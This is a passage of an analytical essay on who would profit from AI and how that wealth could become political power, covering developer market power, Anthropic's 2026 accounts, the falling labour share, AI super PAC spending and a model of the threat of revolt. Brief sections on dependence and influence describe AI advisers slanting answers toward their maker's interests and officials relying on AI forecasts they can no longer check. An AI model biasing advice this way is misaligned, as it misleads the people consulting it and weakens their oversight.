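It would also do little for people in countries that own few of the machines. Growiec and colleagues note that a country's population gains nothing from AI income that goes to foreign owners. Poorer countries have been catching up because they had plenty of workers whom imported equipment could make more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to end if machines can operate without workers. Natural resources would be a weak substitute, since they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners already own many of them.

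### Which owners would collect

When a company replaces a clerk with AI, the savings could go to the AI developer, but they could also stay with the company's shareholders or go to its customers or the developer's suppliers. Who gets them depends mostly on market power, the ability to keep prices above cost because buyers lack good alternatives.

The first reason to expect AI developers to have market power is scale. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs very little, so the firm with the most customers can spread the training cost over the most sales. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more can. The traditional example is a railway, because building a second line between the same two towns would be wasteful. Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing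 Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or close to it, and that machine learning has the features of a natural monopoly.

Success can also lead to more success. More users may generate more training data, and more revenue pays for more computing power. These improve the model, which attracts more users. Marciniak points out that a business that has built its data, security and staff training around one supplier would also find it expensive to leave. The most worrying possibility is that AI will do AI research, so that whoever has the best model improves it fastest. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this the company's core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

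Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think the comparison with railways is wrong, mainly because of what they call fast-following. They argue that training the best model in the world is extremely expensive, but training one about as good six months later is much cheaper. OpenAI spent over $100 million on GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a clearly better one for a little over $5 million and let anyone download it.

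They give two reasons for expecting this to continue. One is that better methods halve the cost of training a given model roughly every eight months, so matching a $1 billion model would cost about $125 million two years later. The other is that capability rises slowly with computing power. If it takes many times more computing power to make a model noticeably better, a rival with a fraction of the leader's budget can stay fairly close. A firm that spends heavily to get ahead can charge high prices only for things its rivals' models can't do, and only until those rivals catch up.

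Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small next to the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, when OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in annual revenue, which is enough to tempt several firms to pay for such training. They expect user data to matter less than it did, because models now improve mostly by practising on problems with checkable answers. Customers also like different products for different reasons, and some will pay for two. Prices have fallen too. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input for o3, then its best public model. That August, it charged $1.25 for o3's more capable successor, GPT-5.

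This is a good argument against a single firm owning the market forever, but a less convincing one that developers will make little money. The $5 million for DeepSeek's model covers the training run but not the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib concede this and answer that anyone can now copy the result. That is fair, but a follower still needs somebody to publish the method or the model. If the firms that publish stopped, followers would have to do much more of the work themselves.

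A constant six-month lag would also matter more as progress speeds up. When models improve slowly, a customer loses almost nothing by using one that is six months behind. If AI research sped up enough to make several years of today's progress in six months, an army or a trading firm using the older model might lose every contest with one using the newer. Such customers would pay a great deal for the newer model, and the leading firm could use it to compete with them instead of selling it. Cheap models from firms behind the leader would still keep down the price of ordinary office work.

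Goldstein and Salib illustrate their argument with a hypothetical 2045, when twenty years of 10% growth have raised annual world output from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each has annual revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1%, about the same as an American grocery store's, so each earns a profit of $100 billion. Their combined profit is less than a thousandth of world output, and wealth may be more equal than it is today.

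They offer this as one possible future, not a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the margin and the share of the economy automated. If the margin were 20%, the four companies would earn $8 trillion, or 1.2% of world output. If they had also automated half of the economy, that same margin would give them about a tenth of world output. This is far below 100%, but no group of companies has ever had a comparable share.

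If AI developers earned low profits, the money could go to their suppliers rather than to ordinary people. Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to AI models, and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated. They mention TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. A supplier with few competitors could raise its prices until it had taken most of what the developers would have earned. Marciniak similarly points out that customers may choose among several models that all run on the same company's chips in the same company's data centres.

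Growiec and colleagues reach this conclusion without assuming any monopoly. In their model, production requires both software and hardware, but software can be copied almost instantly while chips and robots have to be built. Once AI can do all the thinking, hardware therefore limits growth, and its share of income rises towards 100%. In the very long run, the most valuable thing to own may be the data centre rather than the model. That would still be bad for anyone who owned neither. But there are many more ways to own buildings, power stations and machines than to own one of three or four AI laboratories, so the owners might be a larger and more varied group.

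### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's accounts are a good place to look for market power, because it had to publish them for its share offering in November. It made a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The change came from extra computing that it rented at short notice. Its growth also slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

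The filing also includes a much larger "loss" of about $80 billion, but it involved no spending. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic had issued notes that could convert into shares, and recorded them as a bigger liability when the shares rose in value. By his reading, Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

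The poor financial results fit the future Goldstein and Salib describe, but they are weak evidence for it. A company can lose money because competition has forced its prices down to cost, or because it is buying capacity for customers it hopes to have next year. A firm that had to rent $5 billion of extra computing in a hurry does not seem to have been short of customers.

Investors evidently expect large profits later. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and even a twentieth of that in yearly profit would be $75 billion. At a grocery store's margin of 1%, Anthropic would need $7.5 trillion in revenue to make that much, more than a hundred times its current rate. The buyers are therefore betting on higher margins, though they may be wrong.

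Much of Anthropic's revenue will go to its suppliers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's October filing. The amended version, a week later, put its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Contracts this large might also keep rivals out, since a newcomer with a good model still needs computing capacity to run it. A natural monopoly is less likely, however, because most of the cost of serving customers grows with sales, unlike the fixed cost of laying a railway.

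The largest visible gains so far have gone to shareholders, and the biggest shareholders are also suppliers. Amazon and Google had invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic, and their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Converting all its notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a cap currently prevents this. Lichtenberg reports that Google, Microsoft and five companies that make chips or chip parts (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC) bought a combined $26 billion of shares at the offer price.

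Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and supply it with computing, so the contest between developers and suppliers matters less than it first appears. Amazon gains as a shareholder if Anthropic charges its customers high prices, and as a supplier if Anthropic pays high prices for computing. It also keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said they create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. Because Amazon and Google are listed companies, some of the gain reaches pension funds and small investors, but share ownership is very unequal.

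Usage is becoming more concentrated among a few firms. The consultancy Fideres, in *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together rose from about 85% of use of consumer models in 2025 to about 91% in 2026. Three firms can still compete hard, so their combined share does not show whether any one of them could raise its prices. But it suggests that free models a few months behind the frontier have drawn few consumers away, even though they are good enough for most of what people ask.

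Workers' share of output in American businesses outside farming has reached its lowest level since the series began in 1947. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), and 52.7% in the third, according to its *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Pay and benefits were 49.6% of all domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This broader measure is lower partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

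These figures fit the second link of the chain, but AI is probably not the main cause yet. The labour share was falling long before anyone used language models at work, and Anthropic's revenue, even at its third-quarter rate, is less than a thousandth of the $110 trillion the world produces in a year. But the totals can't rule out that AI is helping other companies keep more of what they earn.

Economy-wide data also don't show machines replacing people on a large scale. That should have reduced hours worked and pushed productivity growth well above its usual rate. Since the end of 2019, hours have instead grown by 0.4% a year and output per hour by 2.3% a year, close to its 2.2% average since 1947. Output per hour did grow at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours did not change, but that is only one quarter. Even so, total hours can hold steady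 while people lose good jobs and take worse ones.

Real hourly pay rose by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. American workers are therefore getting slightly richer on average while their share of income shrinks. This is closer to the example with an elasticity of 2 than to the example of the translator who has to match the price of a machine.

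## How wealth from AI could become political power, and what limits it

The oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, the richest American of the late nineteenth century, had a fortune worth about 2% of a year's US output. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that the same share today would be about $600 billion, and that Elon Musk already had more. Amodei can imagine AI firms, chipmakers and the companies that build on them taking in $3 trillion a year, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions".

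He fears that a small group this rich would in effect control government policy, while ordinary citizens would lose their influence because the economy no longer needed them. He thinks this may already be starting. Data centres account for a substantial part of American growth, which ties the government's political interests to the firms' financial ones. He thinks this is why technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government, and why the government is hostile to AI regulation.

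Rockefeller's wealth did not stop Congress from passing the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to deal with companies like his, or the Supreme Court from ordering the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911. To resist the government more successfully, AI owners would need much more money than Rockefeller had, or ways of using it that he lacked.

Amodei has an obvious conflict of interest, since his own firm helps to create the danger he describes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, calls the essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, though he doesn't think Amodei is insincere. Quartz said the warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital". deepbitcheesebrew's *When Power Writes the Rules*, a pseudonymous and partly AI-written newsletter, criticizes a later essay of his on policy, arguing that Anthropic could meet the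 safety rules he proposes but others could not, and that regulators would have to rely on the leading firms for expertise.

Some of his critics have interests too. Vlad Tenev, who runs the share-trading app Robinhood, replied that the real danger was the concentration of economic power among AI's Silicon Valley backers. Hoffman (2026), in *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*, agrees with Tenev but notes that Robinhood would profit if small investors could buy into AI start-ups.

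Not all of Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic. He supports progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warns billionaires that if they oppose a good version they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". But he describes Anthropic as "a policy actor and not a political one", which is hard to reconcile with its part in the 2026 elections.

### Campaign money and lobbying

An owner can pay to elect friendly politicians and defeat hostile ones. If this works, politicians start to fear the owner more than the voters, and the public can no longer get the laws it wants. In the US midterms of November 2026, most of the AI money came through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

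Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two networks of AI super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses a different tracker and gets $72.3 million, of which only $27.9 million came from the side that wants light regulation.

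That side got little for its money. The most it spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future a clearly friendlier candidate.

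This is weaker evidence against the power of money than it looks. The Democrats won so heavily that many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertising. Contested general elections had also received only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending by late October, according to an estimate by The Intercept, a news site, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). And the sums were tiny for the donors. At the offer price, Anthropic alone was worth about twenty thousand times as much as all the AI super PACs spent.

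Owners could therefore spend far more, but the cryptocurrency industry's experience suggests that this might not help. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the industry spent about $170 million on the same elections. It put $64 million into keeping Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. Its main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White explains that the network backs likely winners to reward loyalty and to look unbeatable, because much of its influence comes from politicians' fear of it. Heavy spending can also draw attention to the issue. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that the AI industry's money had made AI more visible to voters, and Bores said much the same about the money spent on his race.

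Owners who can persuade the president don't need to win elections. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* reports that Donald Trump issued an order against state regulation of AI, as the industry had made a priority. He did this even though more than 70% of likely voters in a May 2025 survey wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy, and Congress had almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on state rules. This is better evidence for the third link than anything in the election results. But Trump may have had his own reasons, such as competition with China, and an executive order is easy to undo. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks the Democrats' victory has made strong AI legislation much more likely.

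### A separate set of rules for AI

Governments might favour AI firms even if nobody lobbied them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that Western governments have promised more in pensions and healthcare than their ageing, slow-growing economies can pay for, and that they fear falling behind China. AI looks like a way out of both problems, so he expects them to remove whatever slows it down, including copyright, data protection, and limits on land and power for data centres. AI firms would then operate in a separate sphere with fewer rules, while other businesses would still have to follow twentieth-century labour, competition and environmental laws.

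The state would then become the firms' partner, helping to fund them and protect their models from theft. It might also favour a few firms and hold back their competitors, because it would want the most capable model in the world more than many cheap ones. Carvalho calls this partnership "the AI complex" and expects it to merge with the intelligence agencies, the military and defence contractors until nobody can tell the state from the industry.

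Next, the AI complex would absorb other industries. With government backing, AI firms could raise money cheaply and buy chipmakers, power companies and businesses that use AI. Many of these would earn more inside the complex because they would be regulated more lightly. Companies that stayed independent would face what economists call a hold-up problem. Suppose an insurer replaces claims staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. Once the staff have gone, the supplier can take most of the savings by raising its price to nearly $10 million, and the insurer will still pay because hiring everyone back would cost more.

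This works only if the insurer can't switch to a comparable supplier. Carvalho, writing just after DeepSeek released its cheap model, accepts that the danger shrinks a lot if advanced AI stays cheap to build. The profits might then go to companies that sell AI applications, much as the internet enriched Google and Amazon more than the firms that built its equipment. He thinks those companies could still gain considerable political power. A government could also restrict cheap models on national security grounds, which would protect the leading firms from cheaper competitors.

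Carvalho presents all this as an unlikely worst case worth preparing for. He thought the change could happen step by step, without much political attention, but data centres have already attracted a lot of it. In November 2026, American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that short-term bans might affect about 45% of planned new US capacity. Firms can build elsewhere, and Congress could try to overrule local voters, but it would have to do so publicly.

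### Dependence on AI firms for revenue

Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages. If AI replaces workers, this revenue will fall just as more people need support. Carvalho expects governments to strike a deal in which AI firms pay more tax and gain considerable power over how the government spends it. 80,000 Hours describes a more gradual shift in power. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after people, because healthy and contented workers produce more and pay more tax. If AI firms provided nearly all the revenue, officials would lose that reason and might cater mainly to the firms. Elections would continue, but they might be too infrequent to have much influence on a fast-changing economy.

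However, a government that depends on a firm's taxes can also raise them, and the firm can't lawfully refuse to pay, as it could refuse to make a donation. The firm's bargaining power comes from threatening to leave, stop investing or move its profits. Data centres are hard to move, but a company can easily shift profits by assigning its software and patents to a subsidiary in a tax haven, then charging its other branches for using them. Carvalho expects governments outside the United States to suffer most, because they would lose taxes on wages and have trouble taxing the American firms that replaced the workers.

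The threat would also be weaker if the money went to many owners. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045, the AI companies' profits are too small a part of the economy for any large state to fund itself by taxing them. A government would have to tax landowners, chipmakers, power companies and others with income. Thousands of taxpayers would find it much harder than four would to threaten a government together.

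Carvalho also suggests that rich families could stop trading with everyone else. Today, a family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, payroll and purchases. If it used the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would buy and sell very little, so those taxes would raise almost nothing. The government could tax the land and the robots instead, if it were still strong enough to collect.

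Carvalho concludes that political and economic elites would have no reason to support a universal basic income. He argues that past elites paid for public schools, healthcare and pensions because they needed workers and feared unrest. AI would remove the need for workers. It would also make unrest less likely by helping the authorities find and suppress dissent, and by giving people virtual worlds so absorbing that they stopped paying attention to the real one. He doubts that kindness would be enough, because rich families living apart with their robots would have little contact with other people and little sympathy for them, and in his worst case they would leave everyone else to die.

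If Carvalho is right, the chain breaks at the fourth link and owners supply no income, although his virtual worlds would be a cheap form of provision. But his conclusion depends on elites already controlling the government. While voters control it, a majority can pass a basic income without the elites' support. Amodei's warning about the mob gives billionaires a selfish reason to share their wealth, but only while a mob could harm them.

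### Dependence on AI systems, and the threat to cut them off

A government might also come to depend on AI firms. If their systems drafted its laws, assessed its taxes and planned its defence, officials could lose the ability to do this work themselves or to judge whether the systems were doing it well. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a fictional story set in the 2030s. A council of officials and executives runs American AI development, and a company called Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict disaster. Officials rely on this advice but can no longer check it, and the proposal is dropped without anyone making a threat.

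A firm could also make threats. Carvalho thinks the leading AI firms could punish people, companies and even countries by denying them access to important systems. A country that had handed most of its office work to a foreign firm's AI would face something like a national strike if the firm switched it off. The firm could also give a customer it disliked a slightly worse system, and the customer would find this hard to prove.

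The threat to cut off a customer has the same weakness as the hold-up, since a customer with a second supplier can ignore it. A government can protect itself by buying from several firms and keeping enough trained staff to manage for a while without any of them. It can also build its own systems, as Carvalho recommends to America's allies. The projects he lists include ones in Denmark, India and Japan, but these three use chips or other technology from the American company Nvidia, so they replace dependence on an AI firm with dependence on a chipmaker.

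A firm would take a great risk by cutting off access to its AI for the government of the country where it keeps its data centres, because that government could send the police to seize them. A foreign government could not do this, so threatening to cut off access is more useful against other countries than at home.

### Influence over what people read and are advised

People can oppose a concentration of power only if they notice it and can organise. 80,000 Hours lists several ways AI might interfere with this. Firms could keep their best systems secret. Change might come so fast that only people with the best AI could follow it. An AI adviser's answers might favour its maker's interests, either because the company trained it that way or because nobody checked. Owners could also try to persuade each member of Congress with arguments, money and help with re-election tailored to that person.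 Three products account for about 91% of consumer use, so a bias in all three would reach nearly everybody who consults a chatbot.

80,000 Hours considers this the least studied of the dangers it describes and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration on its own. Nobody knows how much more persuasive AI can become than a skilled human lobbyist. People can also compare what different chatbots tell them, but this helps only where the companies' interests differ, and all of them might prefer lower taxes on AI.

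Widespread use of chatbots has not made people like the AI industry so far. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but the ballot measures leave little doubt that voters disliked data centres. This doesn't show that slanted chatbot advice would fail to win voters over, since there is no sign that any firm tried it.

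### Growth beyond the reach of the state

An owner who became rich enough might not need to influence the state. 80,000 Hours describes how a company with a monopoly on the best AI could "outgrow the world" by expanding faster than everyone else until it had nearly all the resources. Governments might still exist but be unable to carry out any decision the company opposed.

No company earns even 1% of world output today. If one reached 1% and its income then grew by 30% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would earn as much as the rest of the world combined after about 20 years, and 99% of all income after about 40. If its income doubled every year instead, it would overtake the rest of the world in about seven years.

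Even seven years would give governments time to tax the company, break it up or seize it. The company would have to keep its monopoly throughout, and it would need land for its factories and power stations in countries that could refuse permission. The danger is greater if the company has already weakened those governments in other ways, which is why 80,000 Hours worries most about several of these processes happening together.

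Another concern is power grabs, in which a small group takes over a government by force or deception. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, such a group might need hardly any human help. However, coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armed forces have good reason to be careful about whom their machines obey. Taking over one government would also leave the others in place. Wealth might help a group attempt a power grab, but an official who controlled military AI could do it without owning anything.

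### Firms, states or both together

Anthropic openly defied the US government in 2026 and came off worse. In January, Amodei wrote that people had warned him the company might suffer for stating its views on policy, and replied that its valuation had grown more than sixfold in a year of doing so. In March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the appeals court has left the designation in place.

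But the government's advantage had limits. The Pentagon didn't get the product on the terms it wanted, and investors still bought about $94 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. The Pentagon could probably do without Claude because other companies sold models nearly as good. If only one firm had a model that could win a war, the government would have to accept the firm's terms or take control of it.

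Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, which the company could pay. Losing the European market would hurt it far more. But the Commission can credibly threaten to restrict sales only while Europe can manage without the model, and Carvalho expects countries that don't build their own advanced AI to become steadily more dependent.

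States therefore still have more power than AI firms, at least while several firms compete and governments can function without any one of them. This makes it less likely that owners would simply tell governments what to do, but it is much less reassuring for the public. In the Pentagon dispute, the state punished the company for refusing to help with mass surveillance. If governments always win such disputes, firms will learn to cooperate, and officials and executives will share power, much as Carvalho fears. He thinks concentrated power would be most dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian state.

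The public's main protection against such a partnership is that voters can still replace the politicians in it. Carvalho proposes strengthening this protection by choosing some legislators at random from the population, as ancient Athens chose its councils. An owner couldn't fund these legislators' campaigns, because they wouldn't have any, but he could still offer them money or a job later. Carvalho admits that these legislators might be less expert and harder to hold to account.

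He also wants competition authorities to look beyond a firm's share of one market and ask how much of the economy a single person controls. In his example, someone buys 51% of a $100 billion company, which buys 51% of ten smaller companies, each of which buys 51% of ten smaller still. That person controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only about $90 billion of their value.

Carvalho expects AI firms to spend heavily on lobbying and lawyers to stop this kind of reform. He thinks the public may need help from a sympathetic part of the elite, or may have to rely on conflicts among powerful people. One such conflict occurred in 2026, when AI investors and a leading AI firm funded opposing sides in the same elections.

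## Why ordinary people have had bargaining power, and how automation could remove it

Elections protect the public only while politicians who lose them leave office and the police and army obey the winners. In *Power and Constraints in Nondemocratic Politics*, a section of their 2006 book on the origins of democracy, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson distinguish two kinds of political power. De jure power comes from institutions, such as the right to vote. De facto power is a group's ability to get its way by fighting or other means, whatever the law says. People without a vote can have a lot of de facto power because there are so many of them, and once they have the vote, they are more likely to keep it if taking it away would cause trouble.

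Ordinary people can stop working, withhold taxes, refuse to fight or revolt, and those who work for the state can refuse orders. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers shared power in the past and asks whether AI would remove those reasons. It concentrates on reforms that rulers led or helped along, which von Knebel says have been more common and more durable than revolutions.

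### Work, taxes and military service

A strike succeeds when the employer would lose more by holding out than by giving in. Dockworkers can win a great deal if a stoppage costs the port $10 million a day, but very little if the cranes run without them and the loss is only $100,000 a day, however many of them strike. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an internet forum, suggests that workers' bargaining power since industrialisation has been historically unusual. Factories brought large numbers of necessary workers together in cities, where they could organise.

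Workers have recently used this power against automation itself. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* gives two American examples (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task a person can). Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in writing scripts. In 2024, dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, but won only protection against fully automated equipment. Deals like these preserve workers' bargaining power as well as their jobs, since an employer who can't automate will still need them when the contract runs out. But they bind only the employers who signed them, and they don't help workers whom machines have already replaced.

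Von Knebel also finds some support for Carvalho's view that elites paid for schools because they needed workers. But he notes that a school takes decades to yield a return and the whole economy shares the benefit, so a single factory owner had little reason to want one. AI firms still compete hard for skilled people, but they need only a small number of specialists, so this competition doesn't increase everyone else's bargaining power.

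Governments have needed people's money too. According to von Knebel, rulers raised taxes to pay for expensive wars, and citizens demanded the vote in return. Dorrell puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. If wages collapsed, people with no taxable income could not put pressure on governments by withholding taxes.

Military service probably mattered as well. Rulers who wanted mass armies had to ask people to risk their lives, which was easier if they also offered political rights. Von Knebel points out that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. But conscription doesn't always bring political rights. The Soviet Union conscripted millions without giving them a real choice at elections.

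He doesn't expect drones to replace all soldiers soon, and an army of machines would still need people to supply and maintain it. But a government that needed only 20,000 technicians could pay them well without having to offer anything to the millions of people it would once have drafted.

Rulers have also depended on what people tell them. Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy well, whereas free speech and elections let a government know where it is going wrong. Von Knebel thinks this is the democratic advantage most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central authority process huge amounts of data. He may be too confident, because people who fear punishment have good reason to hide what they think, and more computing power doesn't help if they do. AI would have to work out their views from what they do, which is one purpose of surveillance.

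### Officials and soldiers who can refuse orders

A ruler can't put down a crowd alone. In early 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on demonstrators and joined them, and the Russian monarchy fell within days. Surveillance has also required many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, depending on the region, if part-time informers are counted. Any of them could ignore an order, warn a friend or file a useless report.

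AI can already do some of the work of surveillance. By 2018 China had about 350 million surveillance cameras, or one for every four people, and software can search the footage. According to a count cited in the forum essay, at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance by 2019. The essay mainly warns that a government that needs fewer people for surveillance, policing and war "has fewer people whose refusal can constrain it".

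However, each person still needed would matter more. If a few hundred engineers kept an automated army running, one of them could do far more damage by refusing orders than an infantryman. Whoever controlled the army would have to keep the engineers loyal by paying them, watching them or giving them a share of power. The engineers' ability to refuse would help the public only if they took its side. Automation would move this kind of bargaining power from many ordinary people to a few well-paid ones, at least until AI could do the engineers' work too.

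### Whether fear of revolt brought democracy

When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced the bill that became the Great Reform Act of 1832, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson turned this into a general theory, in which elites extend the vote because they fear losing everything.

Von Knebel thinks rulers' fear of being overthrown is unlikely to have been the main cause of modern democracy. His evidence is mostly about gun ownership. Worldwide, heavily armed populations are not noticeably more likely to live in democracies. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Von Knebel mentions the counterargument that citizens don't need to be able to win as long as they can make repression a heavy burden on the government.

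Gun ownership is a poor measure of what rulers feared, though, because a revolution depends at least as much on how many people join it and whether soldiers will shoot at them. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used a better measure, revolutions in other countries, reasoning that these warn rulers and encourage their opponents. In March 1848, for example, as revolution spread across central Europe, the king of Denmark promised the crowd outside his palace reforms that included a wider franchise. Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and tested whether other countries then let more men vote, using the 16 largest events for their main tests.

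In 12 Western European countries, they found that one more revolution abroad went with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, growing to about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75%, which would turn a 4% chance into about 7%. The effect was larger in countries close to the revolution and smaller in countries with more unequal incomes, where the rich had more to lose from democracy. A wider sample of 21 countries showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

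Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To test this, Aidt and Jensen controlled for changes that affected all the countries at once and for the number of influential liberal writers from each country, and the result held. They calculate that unmeasured causes would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as important as the measured ones to explain away the result. But many of the revolutions came in a few waves, such as those of 1830 and 1848, so the century of data contains fewer independent cases than it appears to.

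The same data give some support to the argument about armies. Being at war was associated with a rise of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but had no clear effect on the timing of major reforms.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, describe two further tests. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, the riots that followed droughts raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. In Britain, a rural uprising called the Swing Riots made nearby constituencies more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831. They estimate that the reformers would not have won a majority in the House of Commons without the riots. The unrest in Britain worked partly by changing how people voted, which is different from frightening a ruler into a concession.

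They also quote an objection from the economist Roger Congleton, who studied reforms between 1830 and 1930. He points out that governments usually made these reforms through the normal constitutional procedure, that many reforms did not follow a large revolt, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing obvious. Defenders of the theory can answer that a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, but this makes the theory harder to disprove. Von Knebel is probably right that fear of revolt doesn't explain democracy by itself, but Aidt and Jensen's findings make it hard to deny that it was one of the causes.

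### How much a threat of revolt could win

If fear of revolt has won concessions before, it might also make AI owners provide for the public. How much they would have to provide depends on what people could expect to gain by revolting. *Power and Constraints in Nondemocratic Politics* models a rich minority that chooses how much to tax itself and a poor majority that then decides whether to revolt. A revolution destroys part of the economy, and the poor divide the rest. To prevent one, the rich must satisfy the "revolution constraint" by leaving the poor with at least as much as they would get by revolting. If no tax rate would achieve this, the poor revolt.

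Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution always succeeds once people attempt it. A simplified version can allow for failure:

*T* = (*p* × *s* × *Y* / *n*) − *w*

*T* is the smallest payment to each poor person that would prevent a revolt. If average income across the whole population is *Y* and a fraction *s* of output survives a successful revolt, output per head of the whole population is then *s* × *Y*. Only the poor share it, so if they are a fraction *n* of the population, each gets *s* × *Y* / *n*. If a revolt succeeds with probability *p* and failure leaves the poor with nothing, each can expect *p* × *s* × *Y* / *n* from revolting. Each already earns *w*, so *T* = *p* × *s* × *Y* / *n* − *w*. If the result is negative, the rich need to pay nothing.

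Suppose that 99% of people are poor and half of output would survive a revolution:

| Average income | Earnings of each poor person | Chance of success | Payment to each poor person | Payments as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 100% | about 30 | 30% |
| 100 | 20 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5% | about 25 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1% | about 5 | 0.5% |

In the first case, a successful revolt would give each poor person about 50. They earn 20, so the rich have to add about 30 to prevent a revolt. In the second case, a revolt would give each poor person only about 15 on average, so none of them would risk earnings of 20 for it.

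The third case is an automated economy. Average income is ten times higher, nobody outside the owning 1% earns anything, and armed machines have cut the chance of a successful revolt to 5%. The owners still have to pay each person about 25, which is more than people used to earn but takes only 2.5% of output, compared with 30% in the first case. Automation lowers the payment needed to prevent a revolt by making success less likely, but raises it by increasing the prize and removing the wages that people would have risked. The net effect depends on the size of these changes. If the chance of success fell to 1%, people would get about 5 each, a quarter of their old earnings.

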